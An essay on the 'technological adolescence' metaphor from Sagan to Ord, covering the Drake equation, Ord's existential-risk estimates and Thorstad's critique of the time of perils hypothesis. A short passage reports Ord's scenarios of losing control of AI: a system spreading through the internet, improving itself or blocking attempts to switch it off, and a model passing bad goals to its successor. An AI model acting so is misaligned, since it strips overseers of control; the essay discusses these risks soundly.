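# Humanity's adolescence: Toby Ord's metaphor for a dangerous technological transition

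## Carl Sagan's "technological adolescence"

Several writers on the long-term future have compared humanity to a teenager who is strong enough to do themselves lasting harm but lacks the judgment to prevent it. In the 1970s, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1934–1996) wrote of "technological adolescence", the period when a civilization can destroy itself and has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. The philosopher Toby Ord compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old in *The Precipice* (2020). William MacAskill, also a philosopher, has compared it to an "imprudent teenager", and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, titled a 2026 essay on AI "The Adolescence of Technology".

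Ord defines an existential risk as a risk of destroying humanity's longterm potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a collapse from which civilization could never recover, or a bad social order that nobody could ever undo. Ord thinks the risk is rising because humanity's ability to do harm grows faster than its foresight, restraint and coordination. People now have the means to end their own history, while their wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Sagan had much the same worry decades earlier, and he came to it through the search for radio signals from other stars.

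### How many civilizations, and for how long

In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake pointed an 85-foot antenna at two nearby Sun-like stars for 200 hours and found no artificial signal. The Drake equation dates from the following year, according to *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck*, a chapter in NASA's archive. It estimates how many civilizations in the Galaxy can send artificial signals at any one time. The Center for Astrophysics' *Prospects for Life in the Galaxy* lists the factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets in each system, and the fractions of those planets on which life arises, intelligence evolves and a technological society develops. The last factor, L, is the average time such a society lasts.

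Multiply together everything before L and the result is a rate, R, the number of new technical civilizations that appear each year. The equation then shrinks to

N = R × L

where N is the number in existence at once. The same arithmetic applies to a town: with 100 births a year and a life expectancy of 80, it will have about 8,000 inhabitants.

Sagan was already working on such estimates in November 1962, when he addressed the American Rocket Society. A decade later, in *The Cosmic Connection*, Sagan (1973) put N, the number of advanced civilizations in the Galaxy, at roughly one tenth of L, their average lifetime in years. This means that one new civilization arises every ten years. If L were ten million years, which he thought rather optimistic, about a million would exist today. He called the exercise an entertainment. Astronomers had little evidence for most of the factors, and for L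 they had "no cases whatever".

The answer depends heavily on L, and in particular on a few long-lived civilizations, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one civilization able to send radio signals arises every ten years. If each lasts 100 years, about 10 exist at a time (0.1 × 100). Now suppose that 99% still fail after a century but the other 1% last 100 million years. One of these long-lived civilizations appears every thousand years, so about 100,000 of them exist at once (0.001 × 100,000,000), along with about ten short-lived ones. The surviving 1% therefore increase the total number of civilizations about ten-thousandfold.

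This made self-destruction a question for radio astronomers. If nearly every technical society dies within decades of building its first big telescope, a search of the sky is close to hopeless. If even a small share survive, there may be many signals to detect. Big Think quotes a more pessimistic version from Sagan, in which only a "pitiful few" would "avoid the trap jointly set by their technology and their passions".

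### What one message would prove

Sagan's 1973 chapter on the consequences of contact with extraterrestrial civilizations contains the idea of technological adolescence but not yet the phrase. He wrote that self-destruction was "a possibly common fate" of societies soon after they become technical. He passed on a suggestion that older civilizations might transmit instructions for avoiding it. Communication between the stars would then lengthen the lives of civilizations and so increase their number, an idea he named the feedback hypothesis. He did not know whether this was possible, since societies that had evolved separately for billions of years would differ enormously. He also thought, more modestly, that a conversation in which each reply takes centuries would be some training in patience for governments, which rarely plan more than five years ahead.

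The phrase appears with a stronger argument in Sagan's *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which Smithsonian magazine published in May 1978 and the journal Cosmic Search reprinted in 1979. A society slightly more backward than ours has no radio astronomy, so whoever sends a signal is very probably ahead of us, and most likely far ahead. A society far ahead of us must once have held the powers we hold now, and it has survived them. Therefore, even before anyone decodes it, the signal shows that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence". Sagan was answering people who looked at the nuclear arsenals, the food shortages and the hostility between nations and concluded that the whole system was bound to collapse. Their claim applies to every civilization of this kind, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

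This reasoning is sound as a proof that survival is possible, but only if the sender is truly old, not just older than us. In the invented example, the ten short-lived civilizations have ages spread across a century. Most of them would have been ahead of the Earth of the 1970s, which had had large radio telescopes for only a decade or two, yet all ten will fail. At a survival rate of 1% this hardly matters, because survivors outnumber them by ten thousand to one. At a rate of one in a million, only about ten survivors would exist at a time, and a signal that didn't reveal the sender's age would be as likely to come from a doomed society as from a safe one.

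If the Galaxy holds a million civilizations, Sagan estimated, the average distance between neighbours is about 300 light-years, so a message would show only that its senders had been alive three centuries earlier. His novel *Contact* (1985), in which a signal comes from the star Vega, includes the same qualification. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, people take heart because the senders had not destroyed themselves, "at least as of twenty-six years ago", and infer that self-destruction is not inevitable.

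Receiving a message would not show how many civilizations fail. In the 1% case, 99 of every 100 civilizations destroy themselves, yet 9,999 of every 10,000 signals come from survivors, because survivors transmit for so long. Listeners would get much the same impression if half of all civilizations survived, or one in a thousand. Humanity would learn only that its chance of survival was above zero. That would be worth knowing for anyone who had feared it was zero, but it would not help much in deciding how worried to be.

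The signal alone also would not show how its senders had survived their technological adolescence. They might have built better institutions, been a more placid species to begin with, or been lucky. Sagan hoped that an early message might contain prescriptions "for a passage through adolescence to maturity", but admitted that nothing guaranteed this.

He drew a conclusion from silence as well, and here I think the reasoning is weaker than the rest of the article. 

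If a long, thorough search found nothing, Sagan wrote, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters. Yet a few pages earlier he had listed other reasons why advanced civilizations might go unnoticed: they might use technology that we would not recognize, follow a rule against interfering with beginners, or have lost the urge to roam, which might be typical only of "adolescent civilizations". He thought few of these possibilities could be assessed with confidence. If so, silence is poor evidence for self-destruction in particular. Astronomers had also examined fewer than 1,000 stars by then, about a tenth of one percent of the effort he considered necessary. Dreier (2022), writing for the Planetary Society, reported that still no signals of any kind had been found.

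### The phrase on television and in film

Sagan's television series *Cosmos* first aired in 1980, and he recorded new commentary for its tenth-anniversary release. A blog post titled *Our Technological Adolescence* transcribes what he added to the last episode. The title is the blogger's, and the phrase "technological adolescence" does not appear in the transcript, but Sagan expresses a similar idea. He speaks of a "difficult passage" and asks whether people will learn to use their tools with wisdom and foresight before it is too late. The Cold War was ending, and he acknowledged that humanity had perhaps "decided to choose life", but he pointed out that some 50,000 nuclear weapons remained. A small fraction of them, he said, could cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate caused by smoke from burning cities.

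The best-known use of the phrase is in the 1997 film *Contact*. A panel member asks the astronomer Ellie Arroway what single question she would put to the beings who sent the message. In the wording recorded by Movie Mistakes' *Movie Quote Quiz*, she would ask, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei takes up this scene in his essay. The wording in circulation comes from the film, which came out after Sagan died in December 1996, so the novel's passage about the Vegans' survival is a safer guide to what he wrote. The question is still well chosen, because Arroway already knows that the senders survived but cannot learn how from their signal alone.

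Others have since applied the comparison to new dangers. In National Geographic's *Are We Alone in the Universe?*, an astronomer who grew up reading Sagan's books explains his idea of "cosmic teenagers" and argues that climate change is humanity's coming of age, because any civilization that builds on our scale will alter its planet's climate.

### The time of perils

*Pale Blue Dot* (Sagan, 1994), a book arguing for human settlement of space, gives the fullest statement of the idea. Sagan imagines a sequence of events that may have happened on many worlds. A planet forms, life appears, intelligence evolves and proves useful, and then intelligent beings discover that nature has laws and that experiments can reveal them. Very quickly they gain the means to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely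 through "the time of perils", while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish.

Sagan mentions luck as well as prudence in that sentence, so even the civilizations that survive need not have grown wise. Parents expect a teenager to grow up because vast numbers of teenagers have. Sagan had no such record for civilizations, since Earth's was the only one he knew of and he could not know its future. His comparison therefore describes a stage that some civilizations may outlive and others may not, with no promise of adulthood. About our own, he wrote that "no one can say how it will turn out down here".

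Sagan argues that humanity has reached this stage by citing technologies whose dangers were discovered decades after their invention. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists discovered only in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but researchers did not understand what a large nuclear war would do to the whole planet until 1983. Because so many new technologies were on the way, Sagan thought it likely that further dangers of our own making remained undiscovered.

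This is the evidence behind his remark, later in the book, that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". It is decent evidence that understanding lags behind invention, by about four or five decades in these two cases. It is harder to tell from such a list whether the lag is growing, and some entries suggest it is shrinking. A worldwide ban on making CFCs was coming into force fifteen years after the discovery about ozone, and by 1992 many warheads were on their way to being scrapped.

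Sagan makes the remark while arguing against giving up on science. He considers a return to simple farming under strict control of new knowledge, but rejects it because the controllers would abuse their power and competition would eventually bring the technology back. A return to hunting and gathering would be worse, since the Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of people that way. Neither society could defend itself against a large asteroid. Sagan wanted institutions and behaviour on Earth to change within decades or even years, and he wanted self-sufficient settlements elsewhere so that no single disaster could reach everybody. The settlements would help humanity survive more than they would make it wiser, and they would bring dangers of their own, since his list of hazards includes the technology for moving asteroids.

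Sagan also considered an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott assumed that people alive today are probably somewhere in the broad middle of their species' history. From humanity's age, he calculated that it would last at least 12 more years and at most 8 million, each with 97.5% confidence. The lower limit implies a 1-in-40 chance of extinction within 12 years. Sagan replied that the present is not a typical moment, because technology allows a species for the first time to wipe itself out or leave its planet. He concluded that humanity's short-term prospects were worse than Gott's calculation implied, but that its long-term prospects were better if it survived the short term. He did not quantify either difference, and said he did not know which of the two technologies would have the larger effect. The later hypothesis that existential risk will fall to a very low level and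 stay there is a much stronger claim than Sagan's.

By 1994 Sagan also had doubts about the comforting message from the stars. In a footnote he wonders whether a civilization that had "survived its adolescence" would say so. It might keep quiet for fear of aggressive neighbours, or because it judged that younger civilizations would make less effort to protect themselves if they thought help was coming. Ord used the passage about the time of perils as the epigraph to his first chapter, and used Sagan's name for the period to describe where humanity's growing power has brought it.

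## Toby Ord's comparison of humanity to a sixteen-year-old

Ord's version of the comparison starts from the fossil record. Mammalian species typically last about a million years before they go extinct, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. In *The Precipice*, Ord scales the million years down to a human life of eighty, which gives humanity an age of

200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 80 = 16

and makes it "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". In the same chapter he quotes Sagan's remark about power without wisdom. Ord's sum, however, concerns how long species last, while Sagan's estimates concerned civilizations.

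### Sixteen years or six days

Other reasonable inputs give very different ages.

| Assumed lifespan | Humanity's age so far | Age on an eighty-year scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years (typical mammal) | 200,000 years | 16 years |
| 1 million years (typical mammal) | 300,000 years | 24 years |
| 2 million years (*Homo erectus*) | 200,000 years | 8 years |
| 450 million years (horseshoe crab) | 200,000 years | 13 days |
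| 1 billion years (habitable Earth) | 200,000 years | 6 days |

Most of these inputs are Ord's own. He mentions *Homo erectus* and the billion habitable years in the book, and the horseshoe crab in a talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (Ord, 2020). In the talk, he also allows that humanity may be a little older than 200,000 years. Fossils from Morocco have led many researchers to prefer an estimate of 300,000 years.

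Ord's argument does not depend on humanity being exactly sixteen. On the first page of his introduction, he looks ahead to hundreds of millions of habitable years and places humanity "in its earliest infancy". Eighteen pages later, he calls it an adolescent. Newborns do not endanger themselves with new strength, so the two passages would conflict if the age were essential to his argument.

In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the book, Kritika Maheshwari draws on the philosopher James Lenman to raise a deeper difficulty. We can't tell which stage of life humanity is in without knowing how long it will last, and that is uncertain. If humanity survives another million years, today belongs to its childhood, but if humanity ends tomorrow, today belongs to its old age.

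The million-year figure is still useful for estimating natural risk, because a species that lasts 10,000 centuries on average faces a risk of extinction of about 1 in 10,000 per century. According to Maheshwari, this is also Ord's estimate for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars combined over the next hundred years. In his talk, Ord adds that humanity has survived 2,000 centuries, and that the chance of this would have been about two in a billion if the natural risk had been even 1% per century. The lifespans of other species are probably better evidence, since anyone alive to look back would find that humanity had survived, whatever the odds had been. Either way, humanity would have a great deal of time if it faced only natural risks. Ord's case for danger now therefore has to rest on people's power to harm themselves, and on whether their judgment has kept up with that power.

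### Strength without a guardian

Ord illustrates the growth in power with Hiroshima, where one bomb did as much damage as thousands of conventional bombs. Six years later, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives used in the Second World War.

Ord's best evidence about humanity's wisdom comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, a US warship dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to launch. B-59 also needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard and refused.

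During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders considered invading Cuba without knowing that the Soviets had 158 nuclear warheads there, more than 90 of them meant for use against an invasion fleet. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have become a nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent. He adds that humanity might well have survived such a war.

Ord also looks at what people spend on restraint. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) quotes his example of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. Its annual budget was $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant, and it had four employees at the time. A budget is a crude measure of wisdom, since funding alone doesn't determine whether a treaty works, but this one shows how little governments were paying to watch over one of the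 technologies that worried Ord most.

It is harder to establish whether the gap between power and wisdom is growing, because the two have no common unit. Ord's own chapter describes some progress in moral thinking: wider recognition of rights, less acceptance of violence and, over the last sixty years, concern for animals and the environment. None of that would have helped B-59's captain, who lacked information and a way to reach Moscow. Ord could settle for the more modest claim that present safeguards are too weak for present weapons, which the events of 1962 support well.

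Ord developed the comparison with a teenager in an essay first published by Project Syndicate in 2020 as *Can Humanity Grow Up?* The World Economic Forum republished it that November, and the full text is in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (Ord, 2020). He argues that humanity, like a teenager, is quickly growing stronger, has weak self-control, gives little thought to the distant future, and has too much appetite for risk. In his talk, he illustrates the neglect of the future by scaling a four-year election cycle down to "the next four hours in our life", though on the scale used in his book it would be closer to three.

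Humanity is worse off than a teenager in one respect, because it "does not have the luxury of a caring guardian", as Ord writes. Adults keep teenagers away from dangers they don't yet understand and give them the freedoms of adulthood gradually. Parents can withhold the car keys until a child is ready, but new technologies arrive in whatever order researchers discover them. Nuclear weapons, for instance, came decades before the discovery of nuclear winter.

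### A period that cannot last

Ord dates the start of the Precipice to the first atomic explosion in 1945, when people replaced nature as the main source of threats to humanity's survival. His best guess is that the twentieth century carried about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse. For the twenty-first, he puts existential risk at about 1 in 6, the same odds as Russian roulette and some 1,700 times his estimate for natural risk. He offers these estimates as judgments open to revision, and uses numbers because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 percent.

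He infers from these estimates that the period must be short. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (5/6)ⁿ, which is about 40% for five centuries, 16% for ten and under 3% for twenty. The period ends either when people reduce the risk to a level that is sustainable for a very long time or when a catastrophe occurs. Ord thinks humanity will probably survive, but the arithmetic doesn't show which ending is more likely.

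How long the period can last depends heavily on the estimated risk. At the twentieth century's risk of 1 in 100 per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years. The Precipice began with nuclear weapons, but on Ord's figures it can last only a few centuries because of newer technologies. Maheshwari reports Ord's estimates for this century as 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. Simply subtracting it leaves a risk of about 1 in 15, which would give humanity an even chance of surviving for roughly a thousand years.

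By comparing humanity to an adolescent, Ord presents existential risk as a stage with a beginning and an end, rather than a permanent condition like the chance of an asteroid strike. He also explains why this stage would matter more than earlier upheavals. If the Industrial Revolution had not happened when it did, Ord says, people would probably have turned to fossil fuels later, so its timing mainly affected the pace of history, whereas a mistake during the Precipice could end that history.

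### Ord on AI in 2020 and in 2026

In 2020, Ord argued that humans control the rest of the world because of their mental abilities. He reported that experts thought AI would probably surpass people in general intelligence during this century, and he saw no reason to assume that people would stay in charge afterwards. Developers would therefore have to align the goals of such systems with human interests before the systems became more powerful than people.

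Maheshwari describes the ways Ord thought people might lose control of an AI system: it might spread through the internet, improve its own intelligence, or block attempts to switch it off because it could not achieve its goals once it was off. AI's successes at the time were recognizing cats in pictures and beating people at chess and Go. Ord admitted that his case was speculative, but he held that a speculative case for a large risk can deserve more concern than a solid case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid strike.

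By 2026 Ord was working on AI governance at Oxford, and on 2 July he recorded an interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In the excerpts published by Wiblin (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for "transformative AI", by which he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. The accompanying summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), gives his 80% range as three years to more than a hundred.

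He tells governments not to use such uncertainty as an excuse to pick the date that suits them. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within one year or ten, the town below needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

Ord doubts that AI systems helping to build their successors will set off a runaway explosion of intelligence, though he finds it credible. Even a temporary burst of progress worries him, for four reasons that 80,000 Hours lists:

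- Work on capabilities could speed up more than work on safety.
- A model with bad goals could pass them on to the model it helps design.
- The first laboratory to speed up could gain an overwhelming lead.
- Society could lose its warning shots.

People learned from the harm cars and guns caused much as teenagers learn from scrapes, because the early versions were weak and the harm was survivable. If five years of progress happened in one, society might miss these warning shots, the small accidents that would otherwise have led to regulation.

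Ord proposes a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He prefers this to a pause, after which development would resume automatically, because a moratorium would stay in place until society found a compelling reason to lift it. He thinks building superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He notes that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to some 80 million expected deaths.

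Ord responds to the objection that the United States and China could not check on each other by saying that many people call verification probably impossible after less than a day's thought. He recalls that during the Cold War the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on runways where the other side's spy planes could see them. The example shows that rivals can find ways to verify an agreement, but computer chips are smaller and easier to hide than bombers, and Ord acknowledges that nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China.

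### Can humanity be prudent?

A moratorium would require people to act together on a scale they have seldom managed. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats this as partly a question of character. He regards humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", in a passage quoted in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025). A group agent is a collective that can decide and act, as a company or a state can. Ord calls traits such as prudence and patience civilisational virtues when they belong to humanity as a whole, and he suggests that the mistreatment of animals may be a failure of humanity's compassion. He leaves open whether these virtues matter morally in themselves or only help to diagnose what is going wrong.

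Maheshwari objects that humanity is not an agent. Philosophers disagree about what makes a group an agent, but they commonly require the group to have a procedure for making decisions, and humanity as a whole seems to have none.

Ord concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but replies that every collective has internal conflicts and that we still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. His reply is more convincing for interests than for priorities. Humanity can have an interest in avoiding nuclear war simply because nearly everyone in it does, but a company has priorities because a board can set them. Prudence likewise requires someone able to choose. Ord's reply therefore justifies asking what would be good for humanity, or what people could achieve together, but not yet calling humanity reckless in the way a teenager is.

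Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, tries to fill that gap. He begins with smaller groups, asking whether a group's virtue is just the virtue of its members. The example of science suggests that it isn't. Individual researchers have biases and make mistakes, but shared routines for testing results weed out many of the errors, so the scientific community can be more truthful than its members.

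Philosophers disagree about how much intention a group virtue requires. For Miranda Fricker, the members must commit themselves to a good end because it is good, and achieve it reliably. Beggs requires only that the group consistently behave well. Sandberg applies both accounts to markets, which can make a society prosperous even though the traders are pursuing their own profit. A market is virtuous by Beggs's standard but not by Fricker's.

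The same should hold for vices, which complicates the comparison with a teenager. In an arms race, every government may be acting cautiously while their choices add up to a reckless result. By Fricker's standard, this is not a flaw in humanity's character, because nobody chose the result. A teenager who drives too fast needs better judgment, but governments in an arms race may already have it and instead need a treaty they can verify.

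Sandberg then takes up the objection that history follows fixed laws. Gas molecules move in complicated ways, but their motions average out into a predictable pressure. If human choices average out in the same way, nobody chooses humanity's course, and praise and blame are out of place. Sandberg answers with Karl Popper's argument that new ideas change history and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Small events can also have global effects. At the 1944 Bretton Woods meeting, for example, a particular group of people set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

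This is a good answer to the claim that history is fixed, but it does not show that humanity steers it. Sandberg's own comparison is with an earthquake, which may start when a single grain of crystal slips, and which nobody predicts or chooses. To argue that humanity can steer, he turns to institutions, which gather information, deliberate and coordinate action on a large scale.

For Sandberg, an autonomous agent controls its actions through rational reflection. Humanity has occasionally managed something like this, as with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the gases that destroy ozone. But no authority governs the world's states, and Sandberg concludes that humanity does not currently have much autonomy, though it has far more than it did a few centuries ago. He doesn't think it would need a world government to gain more, since a person with conflicting impulses can also be autonomous.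 His conclusion makes sixteen seem rather too old for the comparison, because a teenager can already make decisions, though often bad ones, while humanity is still developing the ability to make them.

Restraint does not always need a central decision, though. In the 2026 interview, Ord points out that scientists could clone human beings but refrain without inspectors watching every laboratory. "We stopped wanting to do it," he tells Wiblin, and he hopes that AI researchers will come to feel the same about the most dangerous lines of work. This is the simplest kind of collective virtue, in which the group holds back because its members do. It is fragile where a few dissenters are enough to cause a disaster, which makes it less reliable for AI than for cloning, since a rogue developer of superintelligence might endanger everyone.

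Sandberg's last condition is that humanity must have a goal, at least on Aristotle's view of virtue, because a trait is a virtue only in relation to a goal. He suggests that the goal could be the wellbeing of everyone in the civilization, or the civilization's own work of holding together and reflecting on its course. Ord would not accept survival alone as the goal, because he counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, even if it kept humanity alive for a million years. Maheshwari suggests on Ord's behalf that the goal is for humanity to fulfil its potential, but asks how anyone could tell that it had.

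## Does a dangerous period lead to a safe one?

Comparing humanity to a teenager is open to the charge of teleology, which means explaining or judging a process by an end towards which it supposedly tends. A biologist can say that an acorn is on its way to becoming an oak, because oaks have always grown from acorns. There is no such record for humanity, because there is only one and nobody has seen it grow up. People also disagree about what a grown-up humanity would be like.

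Ord can answer part of this charge. He does not promise that humanity will survive, and he thinks the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He is more confident about what would follow survival. Given enough time with humanity's potential intact, he writes, "I believe we have a very high chance of fulfilling it" (quoted by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation). He reasons that a setback is permanent only if it destroys the ability to recover. Humanity would therefore get more chances, but it might keep wasting them. Rethink Priorities gives examples of disappointing futures without extinction, such as one in which the suffering of farmed and wild animals outweighs everything good.

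Biology determines what an acorn can become, but humanity could become many things, including a stable tyranny. Counting only the good outcomes as humanity's "potential" is a moral judgment. Ord is entitled to make that judgment, but the comparison with growing up does not support it.

MacAskill's version is less exposed to this objection. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In it, he compares humanity to an "imprudent teenager". He stresses choices with lifelong effects more than the chance that the teenager will die young. A sixteen-year-old who drops out of school may still be worse off for it at fifty. Teenagers can grow up to be nurses or poets, so the comparison does not require MacAskill to identify one correct form of adulthood.

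MacAskill's comparison of humanity to a teenager only works if humanity has a long life ahead of it. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would last another five centuries on average, and very few choices made today would matter in a million years. His comparison, like Ord's, therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but, if we survive, will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

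### The value of the future at constant risk

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, works out how much depends on this hypothesis. He challenges the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, far more so than reducing poverty or disease. Many people who hold that view also think the risk is very high, and Thorstad argues that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile.

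He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. Let *V* be the expected value of the whole future, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth *V*. So

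V = (1 − r)(v + V)

which rearranges to

V = v(1 − r)/r

At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, this comes to 5*v*.

Suppose that somebody could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. Humanity would be certain to gain *v* and then face prospects worth *V*, so the future would be worth *v* + *V* instead of *V*. The gain is *v*, whatever the risk was. At a risk of 1 in 6, the future's value rises from 5*v* to 6*v*, and at 1 in 100 it rises from 99*v* to 100*v*. Two effects cancel exactly: when the risk is higher, removing it improves the chance of surviving this century by more, but the future after this century is worth less because later centuries are riskier too.

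A century of human life has great but not astronomical value. Thorstad points out that lowering this century's risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

In these models, pessimists' high estimates of risk weaken the case for reducing it, even under more generous assumptions. Suppose that centuries grow in value so fast that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5*v* if it is 20%. If value stays constant but a policy cuts the risk by a tenth in every century forever, that policy is worth only five ninths of *v* at a risk of 20%.

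### What changes if the risk falls

Thorstad finds that one assumption, the time of perils hypothesis, can reverse this result. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 for three centuries and then drops to 1 in 10,000.

- Once humanity is safe, its future is worth *v* × 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999*v*.
- Its chance of getting that far is (5/6)³, or about 57.9%, so the safe period is now worth about 5,786*v*.
- The three dangerous centuries add 5/6 + 25/36 + 125/216, or about 2.1*v*.

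The whole future is worth about 5,789*v*. Removing this century's risk raises the first survival probability from 5/6 to 1. Every term in the sum is multiplied by that probability, so the total rises by a fifth, or about 1,158*v*, compared with a gain of *v* in the simple model.

The next table shows the value of removing all of this century's risk in other cases, calculated with Thorstad's formula. The risk during the dangerous period is always 1 in 6 per century.

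| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 12v | 116v | 1,158v |
| 10 centuries | 4v | 33v | 324v |
| 20 centuries | 1.5v | 6v | 53v |
| 50 centuries | 1v | 1v | 1.2v |

Thorstad explains the effect of a long dangerous period by imagining a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on improving the odds. If it lasts a year, survival is practically impossible, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

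Reducing risk therefore has enormous value only if humanity's adolescence is short and its adulthood extraordinarily safe. In the worked example, total risk falls more than 1,600-fold, to Ord's figure for natural risk alone, so human-made risk would have to disappear almost completely. The comparison with a teenager gives no reason to expect such a fall, since people are more likely to die at forty than at sixteen.

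### Whether wisdom would be enough

Sagan and Ord both hope that people will become wise enough to handle their own power. Thorstad objects that neither explains what this wisdom is, why anyone should expect it to increase dramatically, or how it would reduce the risk so far and so fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad thinks such trends are possible but much too modest to reduce the risk that much.

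Thorstad then examines two of Ord's civilisational virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas a government today cares mainly about its own citizens. But Thorstad says unity could make existential risk at most twenty times more important to whoever is in charge, because many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Only China and India are that large, though, and for Britain the factor would be around 120.

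The calculation also leaves out the main benefit of unity. It measures how much more a united government would care, but the risk could fall by more than that. If two rivals in an arms race became one country, the race would end, along with most of the danger it caused.

Thorstad is more persuasive about patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations or set up citizens' assemblies to represent them, and he accepts that such measures have helped on climate change. But the pessimists need a public willing to make great sacrifices for people who will live thousands of years from now, and Thorstad expects voters would reject any government much more patient than they are.

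All this shows that nobody has yet made a detailed case for wisdom as the way out of the dangerous period, but it does not show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false" in an earlier version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. The later version calls it "not well supported", which fits his arguments better.

### Wealth and space

Thorstad thinks more highly of an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model the risk may rise for several centuries, but under the right conditions it then falls towards zero.

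Thorstad objects that the model makes risk depend on how much people consume, whereas the dangers that most worry pessimists, AI and engineered pandemics, grow with technology. Safety technology, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, can be dangerous too. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but each country would rather let others pay for everybody's safety. These objections cast doubt on whether wealth will be enough, but they don't rule out that a richer world would be safer.

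Settling other planets, which Sagan favoured, would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thorstad doubts that it would help much against a hostile AI or an engineered disease, because both could follow the settlers. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall replies that some settlers would deliberately cut off contact, and that only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. A reader answered that an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably also reach the rest of the solar system, since even today's spacecraft need only about ten years to get to Pluto. Rendall's argument is stronger for settlements around other stars, but if those are thousands of years away, the dangerous period will be long and the lower rows of the table apply.

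### AI as the way out

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. He sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper, though many believers in the hypothesis regard it as their best argument. Rendall says the omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument, and it does limit the conclusion. Someone who expects AI to reduce the risk has no reason to change their mind on learning that wisdom, wealth and space settlement might not.

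Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. *Time of perils*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, lists his reasons, starting with wealth and technology that would make people immune to natural disasters. Rethink Priorities quotes another reason, that AI with the right goals would block threats from AI with the wrong ones, "and many other things". Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a robust state at more than 50%.

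Rendall develops his own reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, published in April 2024. He begins with a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a figure used in the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall thinks the second number is much too low. Countries risk nuclear war for as long as they keep the weapons, but people may face the risk from creating superintelligence only once. That danger ends if they survive the transition or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible.

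This reply is not enough on its own, as Ord's figures show. Suppose that AI stops being a threat after this century, and everything else still poses a risk of about 1 in 15 per century. The future after this century is then worth 14*v*, and removing all of this century's risk is worth 2.5*v*. That is more than *v* but far from astronomical, because the other dangers remain.

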